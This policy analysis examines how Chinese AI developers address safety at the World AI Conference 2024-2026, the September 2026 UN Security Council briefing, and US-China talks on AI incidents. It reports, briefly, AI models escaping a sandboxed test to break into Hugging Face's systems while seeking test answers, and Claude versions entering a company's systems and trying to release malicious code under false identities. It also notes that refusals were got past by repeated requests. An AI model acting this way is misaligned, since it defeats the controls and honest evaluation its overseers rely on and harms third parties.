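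The two bodies may serve different audiences. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) names Russia, Pakistan, Brazil and Ethiopia among the founding members, but none of the initial members of the safety institutes' network. CnAISDA attracts people from Britain, the United States and Singapore, where most of the established institutes' technical work on frontier risks has begun. Chinese companies that want contact with foreign safety researchers would find more of them at CnAISDA's meetings.

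The main evidence for a domestic safety system is what the association's members have done. In February 2026 CAICT expanded its safety benchmark to cover deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. In March TC260, the committee that drafts China's main AI safety standards, set up a working group on the subject. Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory chairs it and Wei Kai is a vice-chair, and both appear on CnAISDA's website. Concordia AI reported that at the group's first meeting Zhou called for efforts to anticipate frontier risks and for mutual recognition of test results between countries. The July dialogue took up mutual recognition.

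This is good evidence that China is developing ways to test for extreme risks, but weaker evidence that CnAISDA is responsible. CAICT launched its benchmark in 2024, before the association existed. IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, which also predates the association, found that Shanghai AI Laboratory was already testing whether models could help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The new work is also incomplete because the tests CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 cover only some of the risks in its expanded benchmark.

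Singer and colleagues suggest that the experts behind CnAISDA may be shaping the thinking of Communist Party leaders. They see a further sign of this in the leadership's study session on AI in April 2025, which called for systems of risk monitoring, early warning and emergency response. But the expert who briefed the leaders that month was Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, which is not a member of CnAISDA. Concern about AI risks had evidently spread beyond the association, and its own contribution is hard to separate from that wider change.

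The work of the association's members matters more to companies than the association's meetings, because that work could lead to requirements. After Xi's speech in July 2026, Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China predicted in DigiChina's forum that China would expand capability testing before release and tighten the rules on what developers may release. CAICT and the new TC260 group would be natural sources for such tests, but only a regulator such as the Cyberspace Administration could make them mandatory.

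## What company representatives say at the World AI Conference

CnAISDA has no known company members, but many Chinese developers go to Shanghai every July for the World AI Conference (WAIC). Their executives speak there, though seldom at the sessions about safety. No serving representative of Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek, Zhipu or Moonshot appears by name in the accounts of Concordia AI's safety forum in 2024, CnAISDA's session in 2025 or the frontier safety forum in 2026. Companies at WAIC have mostly talked about safety at product launches and in brief remarks to journalists.

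### The parts of the conference

Premier Li Qiang spoke at WAIC's opening ceremony in 2024 and 2025. Concordia AI notes that nobody of comparable rank had attended before 2024. Xi Jinping spoke at the ceremony in 2026. The Main Forum, which is backed by several ministries, follows the ceremony and features scientists and former executives as speakers.

Governments hold a separate meeting on AI governance. In 2025 Chinese ministers met representatives of more than 30 other countries and international organisations, and most of the discussion seems to have been about cooperation with developing countries. The 2026 meeting recommended keeping AI away from terrorists and organised crime, according to the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's newsletter *AI Under Heaven—01*. Companies are not parties to these texts, but some of the proposals concern them. The Global AI Governance Action Plan,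 released at WAIC in 2025, called for safety guidelines for open-source communities but did not specify who should write them.

The trade fair is the part of the conference most visitors see. Sixth Tone's *At World AI Forum, Four Signs China’s AI Industry Is Growing Up* reports more than 1,100 exhibitors and over 400,000 visits in 2026. Tencent and Alibaba showed AI products for offices and consumers, and robots filled a whole floor. 李 (2026) reports in *近十项发布密集登场，蚂蚁在WAIC甩出一串“AI全家桶”* that Ant Group launched almost ten products, including a link between its health assistant and Huawei's body-fat scales. At Moonshot's stand, visitors could win free use of its models by following the company on social media. "This is the next DeepSeek moment!" a staff member told Samm Sacks, who described the fair for DigiChina.

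More than 100 smaller forums run alongside the fair. Concordia AI counted 15 on safety and governance in 2024 and 16 in 2025. Organisers include universities, companies and groups such as Concordia AI. In *Forging the Future with Large Models* (2025), SenseTime advertised its own forum as an exploration of how AI-driven productivity could transform industries. On the same day, according to Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Forum on “Global Development and Governance of Artificial Intelligence”* (2025), Tsinghua University held a governance forum at Alibaba's riverside site in Shanghai, though providing the venue did not commit Alibaba to anything said there.

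Closed meetings take place around the public programme. In 2025 they included IDAIS-Shanghai and a workshop on early warning and crisis coordination, which people from industry attended under the Chatham House rule. CnAISDA held its closed-door dialogue during the 2026 conference. None of these meetings is known to have produced a statement in a company's name.

### Officials, customers and foreigners at once

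Executives who speak at WAIC address more than one audience, including officials with power over their companies' business. The Cyberspace Administration published an initiative on AI agents during the 2026 conference, and the industry ministry and the planning agency each released an action plan. Local governments also matter because, Graylin and colleagues report, they give AI firms office space, some computing resources and access to city and provincial leaders, and want shares in start-ups in return.

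Customers and foreigners also attend the conference. China Daily's *Who they are* (2025) reported 1,572 guests from 73 countries and regions that year, including 215 industry leaders. Alex Colville, who writes the ASPI newsletter, calls the conference a "shopfront" where China presents its products and its ideas on governance in a form that international audiences can understand. In 2026, a Tsinghua forum alone drew more than 300 people from governments, UN agencies, universities, companies and civil society, according to Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action* (2026).

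If an executive announced at the conference that the company's new model could break into corporate networks, foreign safety researchers might welcome the candour. But a bank thinking of buying the model might hesitate, the regulator might ask for more tests, and officials in Washington could quote the remark in support of tighter export controls. Praising openness and cooperation carries none of these risks. A company whose engineers are worried would therefore probably still make bland public statements, so such statements are poor evidence of what its engineers think.

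### 2024: a safety forum without the developers

Concordia AI held its Frontier AI Safety and Governance Forum on 5 July 2024. Concordia AI (2024) names more than 20 speakers and panellists in its detailed account of the forum, and none of them was a serving executive of a Chinese company.

The closest to a company representative was Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu who had moved to Tsinghua. He warned of misuse, loss of control, the dangers of AI in robots and existential risk from artificial general intelligence. He asked for clear red lines, ways to identify AI-generated content, and 10 percent of AI research and development spending to go to safety. That is far less than the third that the IDAIS scientists had asked for in Beijing four months earlier, but still a large sum for a company.

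Shanghai AI Laboratory sent four speakers. The laboratory trains its own models, so its staff face some of the same technical problems as a company's, but it depends on the government rather than sales. Its director, Zhou Bowen, also warned of loss of control and presented a "45-degree law" under which safety should improve at the same rate as capability. Shao Jing, who leads its large-model safety work, expected risks to grow in specialised fields such as science. The researchers on Shao's panel agreed that existing methods could not ensure that models were safe.

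Representatives of foreign industry did speak. Chris Meserole, representing the Frontier Model Forum, a group of American developers, recommended testing whole systems under normal and hostile use. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, argued that transparency helps outsiders find flaws. Chinese developers that release open models could have made the same argument on their own behalf.

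Zhipu had signed the Seoul commitments less than seven weeks earlier and would soon have to publish a safety framework. The forum would have been a natural place to describe it. Concordia AI does not say whether it invited Zhipu or any other developer, so the reason for the gap in the speaker list is unclear. A company employee may also have spoken at one of the year's other safety and governance forums.

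### 2025: more safety, few company voices

A year later, safety was more prominent in the programme. CnAISDA's session was one of the conference's two plenaries, and speakers in the Main Forum also raised safety repeatedly. Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Communist Party leadership that April, warned that AI systems that control their own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". Zheng added that rushing to deploy AI might give a company a temporary lead but would probably weaken human oversight.

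This was a criticism of how AI companies compete, and Concordia AI's summary of the flagship sessions contains no reply from a Chinese developer. The business figures it mentions in connection with safety were former executives of American companies. Eric Schmidt, previously at Google, proposed red lines, and Harry Shum, previously at Microsoft, called for regular dialogue between China and the United States on specific topics. Former executives can speak more freely because they are not waiting for a model to be approved.

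Concordia AI also records no company warning about weapons like the one CAICT's president gave in CnAISDA's session. China Daily reported that 215 industry leaders attended WAIC, and Chinese executives had many chances to speak there, but on other subjects, as at SenseTime's forum. Zhu Yibo of StepFun endorsed a strong text on AI deception that week, but at IDAIS-Shanghai, outside the public programme.

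### 2026: Xi's keynote as the official line

Xi spoke on 17 July 2026. In Xinhua's English version, *Full text* (Xi, 2026), his four main points are openness, security, cultural diversity and international cooperation. On openness, he encouraged countries to share technology and support open source. On security, he called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent malicious use and keep AI "always under human control". He also opposed "overstretching the national security concept", presumably a reference to measures such as American export controls.

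Specialists writing for DigiChina found the passage on security unusual. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group observes that Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of such speeches or mention it only briefly. Lu links the change to the progress of Chinese models, arguing that a country near the frontier must address other countries' concerns if it wants to lead. Xi also distinguished "inherent" from "secondary" risks. Rebecca Arcesati thinks "inherent" might refer to flaws in a model's design, but sees no clear sign that the leadership shares foreign researchers' worries about alignment, meaning whether an AI system pursues the goals its makers intended. Paul Triolo, one of the Asia Society's visitors, was more impressed, and heard a leading safety researcher joke that Xi's remarks "could have been written by me".

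Any company can repeat the speech's support for openness and human control in general terms. Monitoring and early warning are harder to endorse convincingly, because a company would have to say which dangers it measures and what result would make it stop.

### Zhipu's case for openness

On the day of the keynote, nearly 30 Chinese and foreign business leaders gave the financial news service Yicai their views on China's AI industry. *Global Business Leaders Share Views on the Future of China's AI Sector* (Peng, Ning and colleagues, 2026) summarises their comments. Most of the Chinese executives talked about robots, factories and finding practical uses for AI. Zhipu is the only one of the best-known model developers included in the summary.

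Zhipu said that competition in AI was not a zero-sum game and that "true security stems from openness rather than isolation". It promised to remain open-source and trustworthy. The statement was part of a survey of business opinion, and Yicai attributes it to the company without naming a speaker. Zhipu did not mention a particular danger or a test that its models had passed.

The sentence closely follows the official line on openness but leaves out Xi's request for monitoring and early warning. It may also have been meant for two governments. Washington restricts Zhipu's access to American technology. Reuters and the Financial Times, cited by Graylin and colleagues, reported that officials in Beijing were considering limits on foreign access to China's most capable models. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, had made a similar argument just before the conference (Popa, 2026, *Zhipu's founder makes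 the case for open frontier AI*). Zhipu gives away its models to win foreign users, so it would lose if either government isolated it.

Xi's support for openness did not settle the matter in Zhipu's favour. Colville points out that Xi's phrase, "open source and openness" (*kaiyuan kaifang*, 开源开放), is an official slogan that dates from a 2017 policy document and covers the sharing of many kinds of research and technology. China could follow it and still keep its most powerful models closed. On 19 July Alibaba announced that Qwen-3.8 would be open, although it had kept the previous version closed. The timing suggests that Alibaba was responding to the speech, but lab leaders told Graylin that such choices were commercial and that the government had not pressed them to close their models.

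Whether openness makes people safer depends partly on who uses the model first. Three days after the conference closed, Zhipu gave an example in a post on the social network Weibo, which ITHome reported. Zhipu described a break-in at Hugging Face in which two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, had escaped from an isolated test and entered the site's systems. Hugging Face's security staff wanted to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but commercial closed models refused to process logs that contained real attack code and passwords. The staff instead ran Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on their own computers and finished in hours what might have taken days.

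The defenders in this example benefited because they could use GLM-5.2 without asking anyone's permission and keep sensitive data in their own hands. But attackers can download the model on the same terms. On the day of Xi's speech, the British AI Security Institute published tests in which GLM-5.2 was the most capable open model at cyberattack tasks, matching closed models released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it trailed closed models by about seven months. According to the ASPI newsletter, the institute worried that defenders would have only a short time to prepare before such abilities spread without safeguards. To complete its argument, Zhipu would also need to explain what it does before release to make its models less useful to attackers.

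### Robots, agents and the safety of products

Other companies at the 2026 conference were more specific than Zhipu, mainly about risks in the products they sell. Tony Li of Keenon Robotics, which makes delivery and cleaning robots, asked for a system under the new World AI Cooperation Organization to assess the safety of humanoid robots. He also wanted China to write safety standards quickly and use its head start to influence international rules. Stricter standards would protect people from dangerous machines and could also help an established manufacturer compete with newcomers.

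On 19 July, Ant Group's Chen Liang warned that the risk to trust becomes harder to ignore as AI agents grow stronger. ITHome's *蚂蚁集团副总裁陈亮* (2026) identifies Chen as a vice-president and the chief technology officer of the group's security business. Chen argued that agents are becoming a new kind of operating system and need a matching foundation of trust. Ant's approach is to build security into the system from the start and make connections between agents trustworthy. Its related products included one operating system for agents on smart glasses and headphones and another for large businesses. Chen's concern may be sincere, but raising it at a trade fair also helped introduce Ant's solution.

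Xie Yunpeng of Yunji, which supplies robots to hotels, told a reporter for the state economic newspaper 经济参考报 that customers used to ask whether a robot might leak data. Now they also want to know why it made a decision and whether anyone can trace what went wrong (*AI迈入智能体时代 安全能力建设提速*, 2026). This is one of the more useful company remarks from the conference because it shows that the pressure comes from customers. A hotel can refuse to buy a robot whose actions nobody can explain, but no customer is in a similar position to demand that a developer test whether its models could help with biological weapons.

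### The turn to cybersecurity

The main frontier safety forum took place on the morning of 19 July. A report by the state broadcaster CCTV, republished by 第一财经 as *多份AI安全治理成果在上海集中发布* (2026), said more than 20 experts and decision-makers attended, including experienced staff of leading AI companies in China and abroad. Neither this report nor the economic newspaper names those companies. Chinese developers may well have spoken about serious risks there, but these accounts attribute no specific statements to them.

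None of the named speakers came from an AI developer. Yoshua Bengio warned that safeguards might not keep up with capabilities, and Wei Kai of CAICT called testing a guide for technical progress. Du Yuejin of Zhejiang University told the economic newspaper that an agent combines a model with data, tools, permissions and business processes, so a failure in one can spread to the others. He said an agent that works is not necessarily safe to use in finance, electricity, government or research.

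Concordia AI and its partners, including some companies, released several pieces of work at the forum. The most relevant to developers was a new version of a platform that monitors more than 80 models from 16 companies for five risks: cyberattacks, biological threats, chemical threats, harmful manipulation and loss of control. They also published a draft report on responding to emergencies caused by frontier AI. Outsiders can compare work like this with a company's general assurances.

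Brian Tse, Concordia AI's founder, saw a shift in emphasis across the conference and told Sixth Tone that discussion in China had turned more to cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, especially the risks that frontier models pose to them. Many experts at the forums feared that threats were developing faster than society's defences. Sixth Tone also reported more attention to autonomous agents and less to harmful text from chatbots.

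Recent events help explain the change. Besides the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic had developed Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, and in the British tests, Chinese open models were only months behind closed ones. Cybersecurity is also an easier subject for a Chinese company than loss of control. The word *anquan* already covers it, businesses buy it, and both Washington and Beijing want to keep criminals out of their power grids. However, Tse was describing what experts discussed, and the change is much harder to find in what the developers said.

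### The statements by risk

The table sorts the statements from the three conferences by the danger each speaker named. "None reported" means the published accounts contain no such statement by a Chinese company.

| Risk | Chinese companies | Other speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Content and fraud | None reported | Zhang Ya-Qin (2024) on identifying AI-generated content |
| Cybersecurity | None reported at WAIC. Zhipu posted on the subject three days after the 2026 conference | Brian Tse (2026) on frontier models and infrastructure |
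| Misuse for weapons | None reported | CAICT's Yu Xiaohui (2025) on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Loss of control | None reported | Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhou Bowen (2024), Zheng Nanning (2025), Xi Jinping (2026) |
| Reliability of robots and agents | Keenon, Ant Group and Yunji (2026) | Du Yuejin (2026) on failures that spread |

The empty cell for content and fraud is surprising, because Chinese companies spend much of their compliance effort on content. They may see little reason to discuss it at an international event when rules already set out what they must do. The empty cells for weapons and loss of control are more significant, because these subjects were hardly forbidden by July 2026. Academics, a government think tank and eventually the president had named at least one of these dangers in Shanghai.

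Journalists and organisers chose which remarks to print, and they may have found a quotation about robots more interesting than one about test procedures. With so many forums, some company statements have surely gone unreported. The table is better evidence of what companies emphasised in public than of everything their employees said.

### Safety as a compliance duty

Private conversations with visitors offer a check on what executives say on stage. Alvin Wang Graylin, Paul Triolo and Ran Guo travelled to the 2026 conference for the Asia Society, an American non-profit. Graylin concluded that Chinese frontier labs "generally treat safety as a compliance obligation" rather than a research priority of their own. Developers follow the government's rules and already find them burdensome. He found little attention to weapons misuse and reported that loss of control was largely absent from the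 labs' priorities, although some safety institutions were taking more interest in it.

The finding is based on conversations with lab leaders, engineers and people close to the regulators, and on what the visitors saw at the conference. The published account does not include these people's names, how many there were, or a common set of questions. Readers therefore can't tell whether the finding applies equally to Zhipu, whose leaders have signed several statements on extreme risks, and to companies that have signed none. Still, the people Graylin met had little reason to invent a lack of interest in safety, since it reflects badly on their own industry.

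The companies' behaviour that month supports part of the finding. On 15 July, two days before WAIC opened, new Chinese rules on chatbots that imitate human personalities came into force. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had already shut down the features that let users create such characters. ByteDance's platform had hosted more than 8 million of them by May 2024, according to the ASPI newsletter. These companies evidently act quickly when a rule has a deadline and a regulator to enforce it, even if they have to give up a feature, but no comparable rule required them to test for loss of control.

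Triolo left the same conference more hopeful. He saw safety institutes and major developers taking part together in technical workshops and policy discussions, and described a "major evolution in thinking" since 2025. But his detailed examples come from Shanghai AI Laboratory, Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi's institute in Beijing, not from companies. Triolo's account and Graylin's can both be right if research on extreme risks is growing quickly at institutions like these but only slowly at companies.

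Several of Graylin's contacts put some of the blame on Washington. They argued that if the United States really prioritized safety, it would let Chinese labs have more computing power, because labs that are short of it are more likely to cut corners. The argument has some merit, since testing an agent properly means running long tasks many times, and scarce chips can't be used for training while they are running tests. The ASPI newsletter, which is critical of the Chinese government's AI policy, also gives export controls as one reason for the weak safeguards of some Chinese models.

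The argument is also convenient for companies that want the controls lifted, and a lab that got more chips could use them all to build a more capable model instead of for safety work. Some basic safety measures need hardly any computing power, such as publishing the results of tests already done or saying which capabilities would delay a release. Finding a weakness can also take little computing power. The British institute got past DeepSeek's refusals to help with cybersecurity tasks by repeating the request a few times. Fixing such a flaw takes more work, but a shortage of chips does not explain why a developer would fail to notice it.

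Graylin advises talking about misuse. He expects Chinese labs to respond better to proposals for stopping criminals and terrorists from using AI in cyber, biological and chemical attacks than to proposals about AI escaping human control. Several people he met volunteered support for an international safety-testing standard modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

### When someone asks the developers directly

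Four months after WAIC, staff from DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax discussed some of these problems in public at another state-backed event, the World Internet Conference's Wuzhen summit. During a discussion of open-source AI on 3 November 2026, the moderator, Wang Jian, who directs a research laboratory in eastern China, asked them how to deal with safety once anyone can obtain a model.

Liu Dayiheng, who leads Alibaba's work on the Qwen language models, acknowledged that open releases are irreversible and that users can get around a model's built-in safeguards. *在乌镇，对话开源AI的未来* (贾, 2026) reports that Liu also criticised the idea of restricting access according to a model's present abilities, because later training might unlock abilities that nobody had measured. Liu preferred to look for solutions outside the model, in laws and industry norms. The objection is serious, but Liu was also opposing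 a rule that could stop Alibaba from releasing its best models.

Gao Xi, a research engineer at DeepSeek, accepted that open release could worsen AI's safety problems but insisted that closed models had them too. He mentioned both malicious users and risks that come from AI itself. According to Guangming Online's *人工智能乌镇对话* (2026), he said that DeepSeek was studying how to analyse its models and limit some of their capabilities, and that the research was unfinished. If so, at least one leading lab is doing some safety research of its own, which Graylin's general finding would not suggest. Guangming Online does not report which capabilities DeepSeek would limit.

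## Invitations not taken up: the UN Security Council and a US delegation in 2026

DeepSeek was apparently preparing to speak to the UN Security Council about AI risks six weeks before its engineer answered questions about safety in Wuzhen. When the Council met on 23 September 2026, neither DeepSeek nor any other Chinese company was among the reported speakers. In July, some of China's leading technology companies had also not granted meetings to a commission that advises the US Congress. In both cases somebody reportedly wanted the companies to take part, whereas Chinese developers may have been absent from the G7 meeting at Évian simply because they were not invited.

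### Why France called the Council meeting

Britain convened the UN Security Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, and the United States convened the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). The speakers who briefed the first meeting were the UN Secretary-General, Jack Clark of the American company Anthropic, and Zeng Yi of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences (China Daily, 2023).

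France held the Council's presidency in September 2026. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, explained the choice of subject in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), an article for the magazine Le Grand Continent. He was reacting to two sets of accidents that summer. One was the break-in at Hugging Face from 9 to 13 July, in which OpenAI's models were looking for the answers to a test. In the other, several versions of Anthropic's Claude entered a company's systems without permission and tried to release malicious code under false identities. Barrot therefore decided to summon Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face.

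Two of these companies had built the models involved, and the third had been a victim. No Chinese developer had caused either set of accidents, so France had less reason to question one. But the note France circulated before the meeting was broader. It covered malicious use of AI and loss of control over advanced models, which both concern companies that release powerful models openly.

### Two versions of the guest list

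Reuters reported on 22 September, the day before the meeting, that two people familiar with the matter expected DeepSeek to address the Council alongside American companies (relayed in Stanciuc, 2026, *DeepSeek to brief UN Security Council on AI risks this week*). One of them said that Moonshot and several other Chinese developers had also been invited to speak. The same person said that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, would probably not go in person and that the plans could still change. Neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot had responded to Reuters' requests for comment.

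A French official gave a different account the same day. According to The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026), the official said four people would brief the Council at the start of the session: Yoshua Bengio, then Altman, Amodei and Delangue.

Reuters' sources may have been describing a plan that had already fallen through, France may have left out speakers who had not confirmed, or the Chinese companies may have been due to speak later in the session. Only one unnamed source said that several Chinese companies had been invited, so the invitations are less certain than they appeared in headlines.

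Chinese media nevertheless repeated the news on the day of the meeting. 红星新闻's headline, *联合国安理会将讨论AI安全问题，中美AI巨头公司受邀出席* (2026), said that AI giants from both China and the United States had been invited. Zhang's article for the state-run Global Times, *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (2026), went further and said that representatives of both DeepSeek and Moonshot were expected to brief the Council. In Stanciuc's account of the Reuters story, Moonshot was invited, but only DeepSeek was expected to speak.

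### Who spoke

The four people on the French official's list spoke. Altman was in the chamber, and Amodei and Delangue took part by video. Xinhua's Chinese-language report and *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) both name these four as the invited speakers, and neither mentions a Chinese company.

These reports are very unlikely to have overlooked a Chinese speaker. Xinhua is China's state news agency, and another state outlet had just presented the invitation as proof of the growing role of Chinese firms. Xinhua would have given a DeepSeek representative at the Council a prominent place in its story. The reports are weaker evidence against quieter participation. A company employee could have listened from the gallery or handed a text to a delegation without any journalist noticing, though there is no sign that either happened.

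DeepSeek, Moonshot, France and the Chinese government have also given no public explanation. Without one, the reports support at most the conclusion that the invitations were not taken up. The companies may have declined, accepted and then withdrawn, or never received a formal invitation.

### What China's ambassador and the executives told the Council

Fu Cong, China's permanent representative to the UN, spoke for China. The table compares Xinhua's summary of his speech with the executives' remarks, mostly as reported in Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

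| Subject | Fu Cong | Executives of American companies |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Act firmly against abuse by terrorists, extremists and international criminal gangs | Amodei: agree to prohibit the use of AI to develop biological weapons |
| Human control | In military uses, people must always make the final decision | Altman: build no system without strong evidence that it can be monitored and kept safe. Amodei: test models for loss of control |
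| Incidents | Improve emergency response and cooperation across borders | Altman: report and classify incidents quickly. Amodei: notify other countries of the serious ones. Delangue: make companies share full records of what their agents did |
| Standards | Coordinate national strategies, rules and technical standards | Altman and Amodei: common standards for testing frontier models |
| Openness | Encourage open source and reject exclusive "small circles" | Delangue: use more open-source tools, so that a few companies or countries do not hold all the power |
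| Institutions | Make the UN the main channel and give developing countries a stronger voice | Amodei: start with narrow agreements, and let states verify each other's commitments |

Fu, Altman and Amodei all wanted governments to cooperate when something goes wrong, and Fu and Amodei both named misuse as a danger. Fu also referred to "inherent and secondary" risks, the categories Xi had used in Shanghai in July.

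Fu and Altman differed mainly on who would have to act. Fu spoke about the rights and duties of states, saying that countries should be free to choose their own AI products and that forcing them to take sides would split technical standards and harm smaller nations. Fu also said that AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people. Xinhua's summary includes no duties for developers, no test results and no mention of the summer's accidents. Altman described a condition that companies should meet before building a system. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Altman also said OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again.

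An ambassador can't make a statement like that for DeepSeek. Fu could commit China to better emergency response, but only the company could tell the Council whether its agents had ever escaped from a test, or what would make it delay a model. With Altman and Amodei present, Bengio told the ambassadors that the companies building the most powerful systems admit to catastrophic risks yet "offer no convincing technical solutions". The criticism may apply to Chinese developers too, but none of them had to respond.

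The American executives also asked for more than their government wanted. They called for shared international rules, while the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026), which quotes Kratsios, describes the American and Chinese governments as taking opposite positions. If a Chinese executive had spoken at the same meeting, it would have shown whether a Chinese developer could go beyond the speech by China's ambassador. For example, a speaker from DeepSeek could have endorsed Altman's condition, which is compatible with everything Fu said but demands much more of a company.

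Delangue told the Council how Hugging Face's staff had fallen back on an open Chinese model during the break-in, the episode that Zhipu had already publicised on Weibo. The best argument for Chinese open models came from the head of an American company that hosts them and gains from their popularity. No Chinese developer was there to make that argument or to answer questions about attackers using the same model.

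### The commission that could not get its meetings

The other case happened in China and involved the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that reports to Congress every year on China's military, economy and technology. In July 2026 its delegation visited Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai, the first such trip in seven years, according to *Chinese tech firms' 'snub' to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* (Razdan, 2026). The delegates met government officials, think tank experts, diplomats and business representatives, and discussed AI, biotechnology, economic security and regional affairs.

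Mike Kuiken, the commission's vice-chairman, said afterwards that the commission had been unable to get many of the meetings it wanted, including some with leading Chinese technology companies. He called this "itself a data point". Kuiken did not name the companies in that remark, so it can't be counted against any particular one. It is also unclear whether the companies refused or did not reply.

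A meeting with the commission would have differed from a safety dialogue because the delegates were collecting material for a report to lawmakers who decide on sanctions and trade restrictions, and AI safety was at most one of their subjects. A company could be eager to discuss biological weapons with foreign scientists and still want to avoid this visit. The case is better evidence of how Chinese companies treat official American bodies than of how they think about safety.

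### Comparing the explanations

Chinese companies were absent from several foreign venues before 2026. Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek, for example, never joined the Seoul commitments. Observers' comments and the circumstances suggest a few reasons for such absences. No company has confirmed any of them for July or September, so each can be judged only by how well it fits what happened.

**The state may have told the companies not to meet the delegation.** The analysts in Razdan's article held a general version of this view. They thought the companies' decision about the July visit reflected Beijing's increasingly selective approach to AI diplomacy. This is plausible, since a Chinese company would probably consult officials before meeting people who report to the US Congress. But Chinese officials received the delegation, so the government had no general policy of avoiding it. The government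 may have reserved the talks for its own officials, or the companies may have decided for themselves. Razdan's account of the trip cites no order, and Kuiken did not mention one.

For the Council meeting, the known evidence suggests that officials did not keep DeepSeek away. The Global Times article appeared on the evening of 23 September in Beijing, which was morning in New York. It quoted Chinese experts who praised the companies' participation, and it repeated the foreign ministry's position that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI. If officials had already told DeepSeek not to attend, the newspaper evidently didn't know. They could still have intervened later that day, but there is no report that they did.

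A ban on foreign travel doesn't explain either case well. The commission came to the companies' own cities. A ban might keep a Chinese researcher out of New York, but Amodei and Delangue both spoke to the Council by video, and a DeepSeek employee could presumably have done the same from Hangzhou. Restrictions on contact with foreigners would fit better, though nothing reported about the two cases mentions them either.

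**American sanctions and accusations.** The timing supports this explanation in both cases. The commission arrived as the US government was accusing Moonshot of improperly using Anthropic's models. On 8 September three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, formally accused six Chinese companies, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). The alleged method was distillation, which means training a model on the output of another developer's model. The agencies also wrote that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. China rejected the accusation as groundless.

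Two weeks later, a speaker from DeepSeek or Moonshot would have addressed the Council alongside Amodei, whose company said it was a victim of such copying. Amodei had also published an essay on 12 September arguing that a Chinese lead in AI "would pose grave danger" to the world. A Chinese executive, or the company's lawyers, could easily have decided that the meeting was not worth attending.

This explanation does not fit the order of events well. Reuters' sources still expected DeepSeek to speak on 22 September, two weeks after the formal accusation and ten days after the essay. If they were right, DeepSeek knew about both and still planned to go. American penalties also have not ended Chinese executives' participation in international discussions. Zhipu had been on Washington's export blacklist for months when its chief executive signed the statement on superintelligence in October 2025.

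**Commercial caution.** The companies had little to gain from meeting the commission. Nobody suggested that a good meeting would get a company removed from a sanctions list, and anything its staff said might appear in a report to Congress. A company that declined risked little more than unflattering press coverage.

The Security Council invitation offered a better balance of benefit and risk. A developer that wants foreign customers could have promoted open models to representatives of many governments, including some from countries that resent their dependence on American technology. Pakistan's delegation, for example, warned that safety measures must not become a way of denying countries technology, according to Roytburg. The risk was that the speaker would also have to discuss loss of control and malicious use, when Chinese companies had said very little publicly about either in relation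 to their own models. Commercial interest could therefore have led a company to accept or decline.

One possible explanation is that there was nobody suitable to send. A briefing to the Security Council calls for someone who can explain technical risks, represent the company and avoid embarrassing its government. DeepSeek's founder, Liang, was apparently not going, and Reuters' sources did not say who would take his place, which could mean that the company had trouble finding somebody. DeepSeek did send a research engineer to the public discussion in Wuzhen six weeks later. This weakens the explanation but does not rule it out, because answering a few questions in Chinese is much easier than addressing ambassadors. The explanation is less convincing for the July meetings, since receiving visitors at the office takes little preparation and large technology companies employ people to do it.

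The July case is easier to explain, because the companies seem to have objected to this particular visitor. In the same month, lab leaders and engineers in Shanghai talked to visitors from the Asia Society, who had no official role and did not name the people they met. Neither group of visitors named the companies, so they may have approached different ones. But the comparison suggests that Chinese labs were still willing to talk to Americans when doing so left no record that Congress might use.

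The absence from the Security Council is harder to explain. If someone changed their mind late, the accusations of copying are the most obvious reason. But there may have been no change of mind, and the French official's list may have been right from the start.

### Companies and the US-China dialogue

Meanwhile, the US and Chinese governments had begun to talk about AI directly. In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi discussed an official dialogue but did not formalise it. On 20 September, after meeting Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue now existed. China's commerce ministry confirmed four days later that the first round had taken place.

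Bessent also said that the United States had proposed a system for it and China to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not explain how it would work. By October, the Center on International Cooperation was referring to a narrow US-China deal on AI incidents.

None of these announcements gives companies a role. Lim and Kok say the plan is missing private-sector involvement. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told them that companies in both countries would keep pressing for an advantage whatever their governments agreed.

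The omission is a practical problem because companies are usually the first to know about an incident. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the two companies held the useful records. Before Beijing could warn Washington about a similar accident at DeepSeek, someone at DeepSeek would have to notice it, recognise that it was serious and tell an official. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested that the two governments agree on contact points, categories of incident and emergency procedures. These would help officials exchange information, but the governments would still need rules on what a developer must report and how quickly. China's rules for frontier models already rely on companies' timely reports to the government, so an alert system could build on that duty without any company joining the talks.

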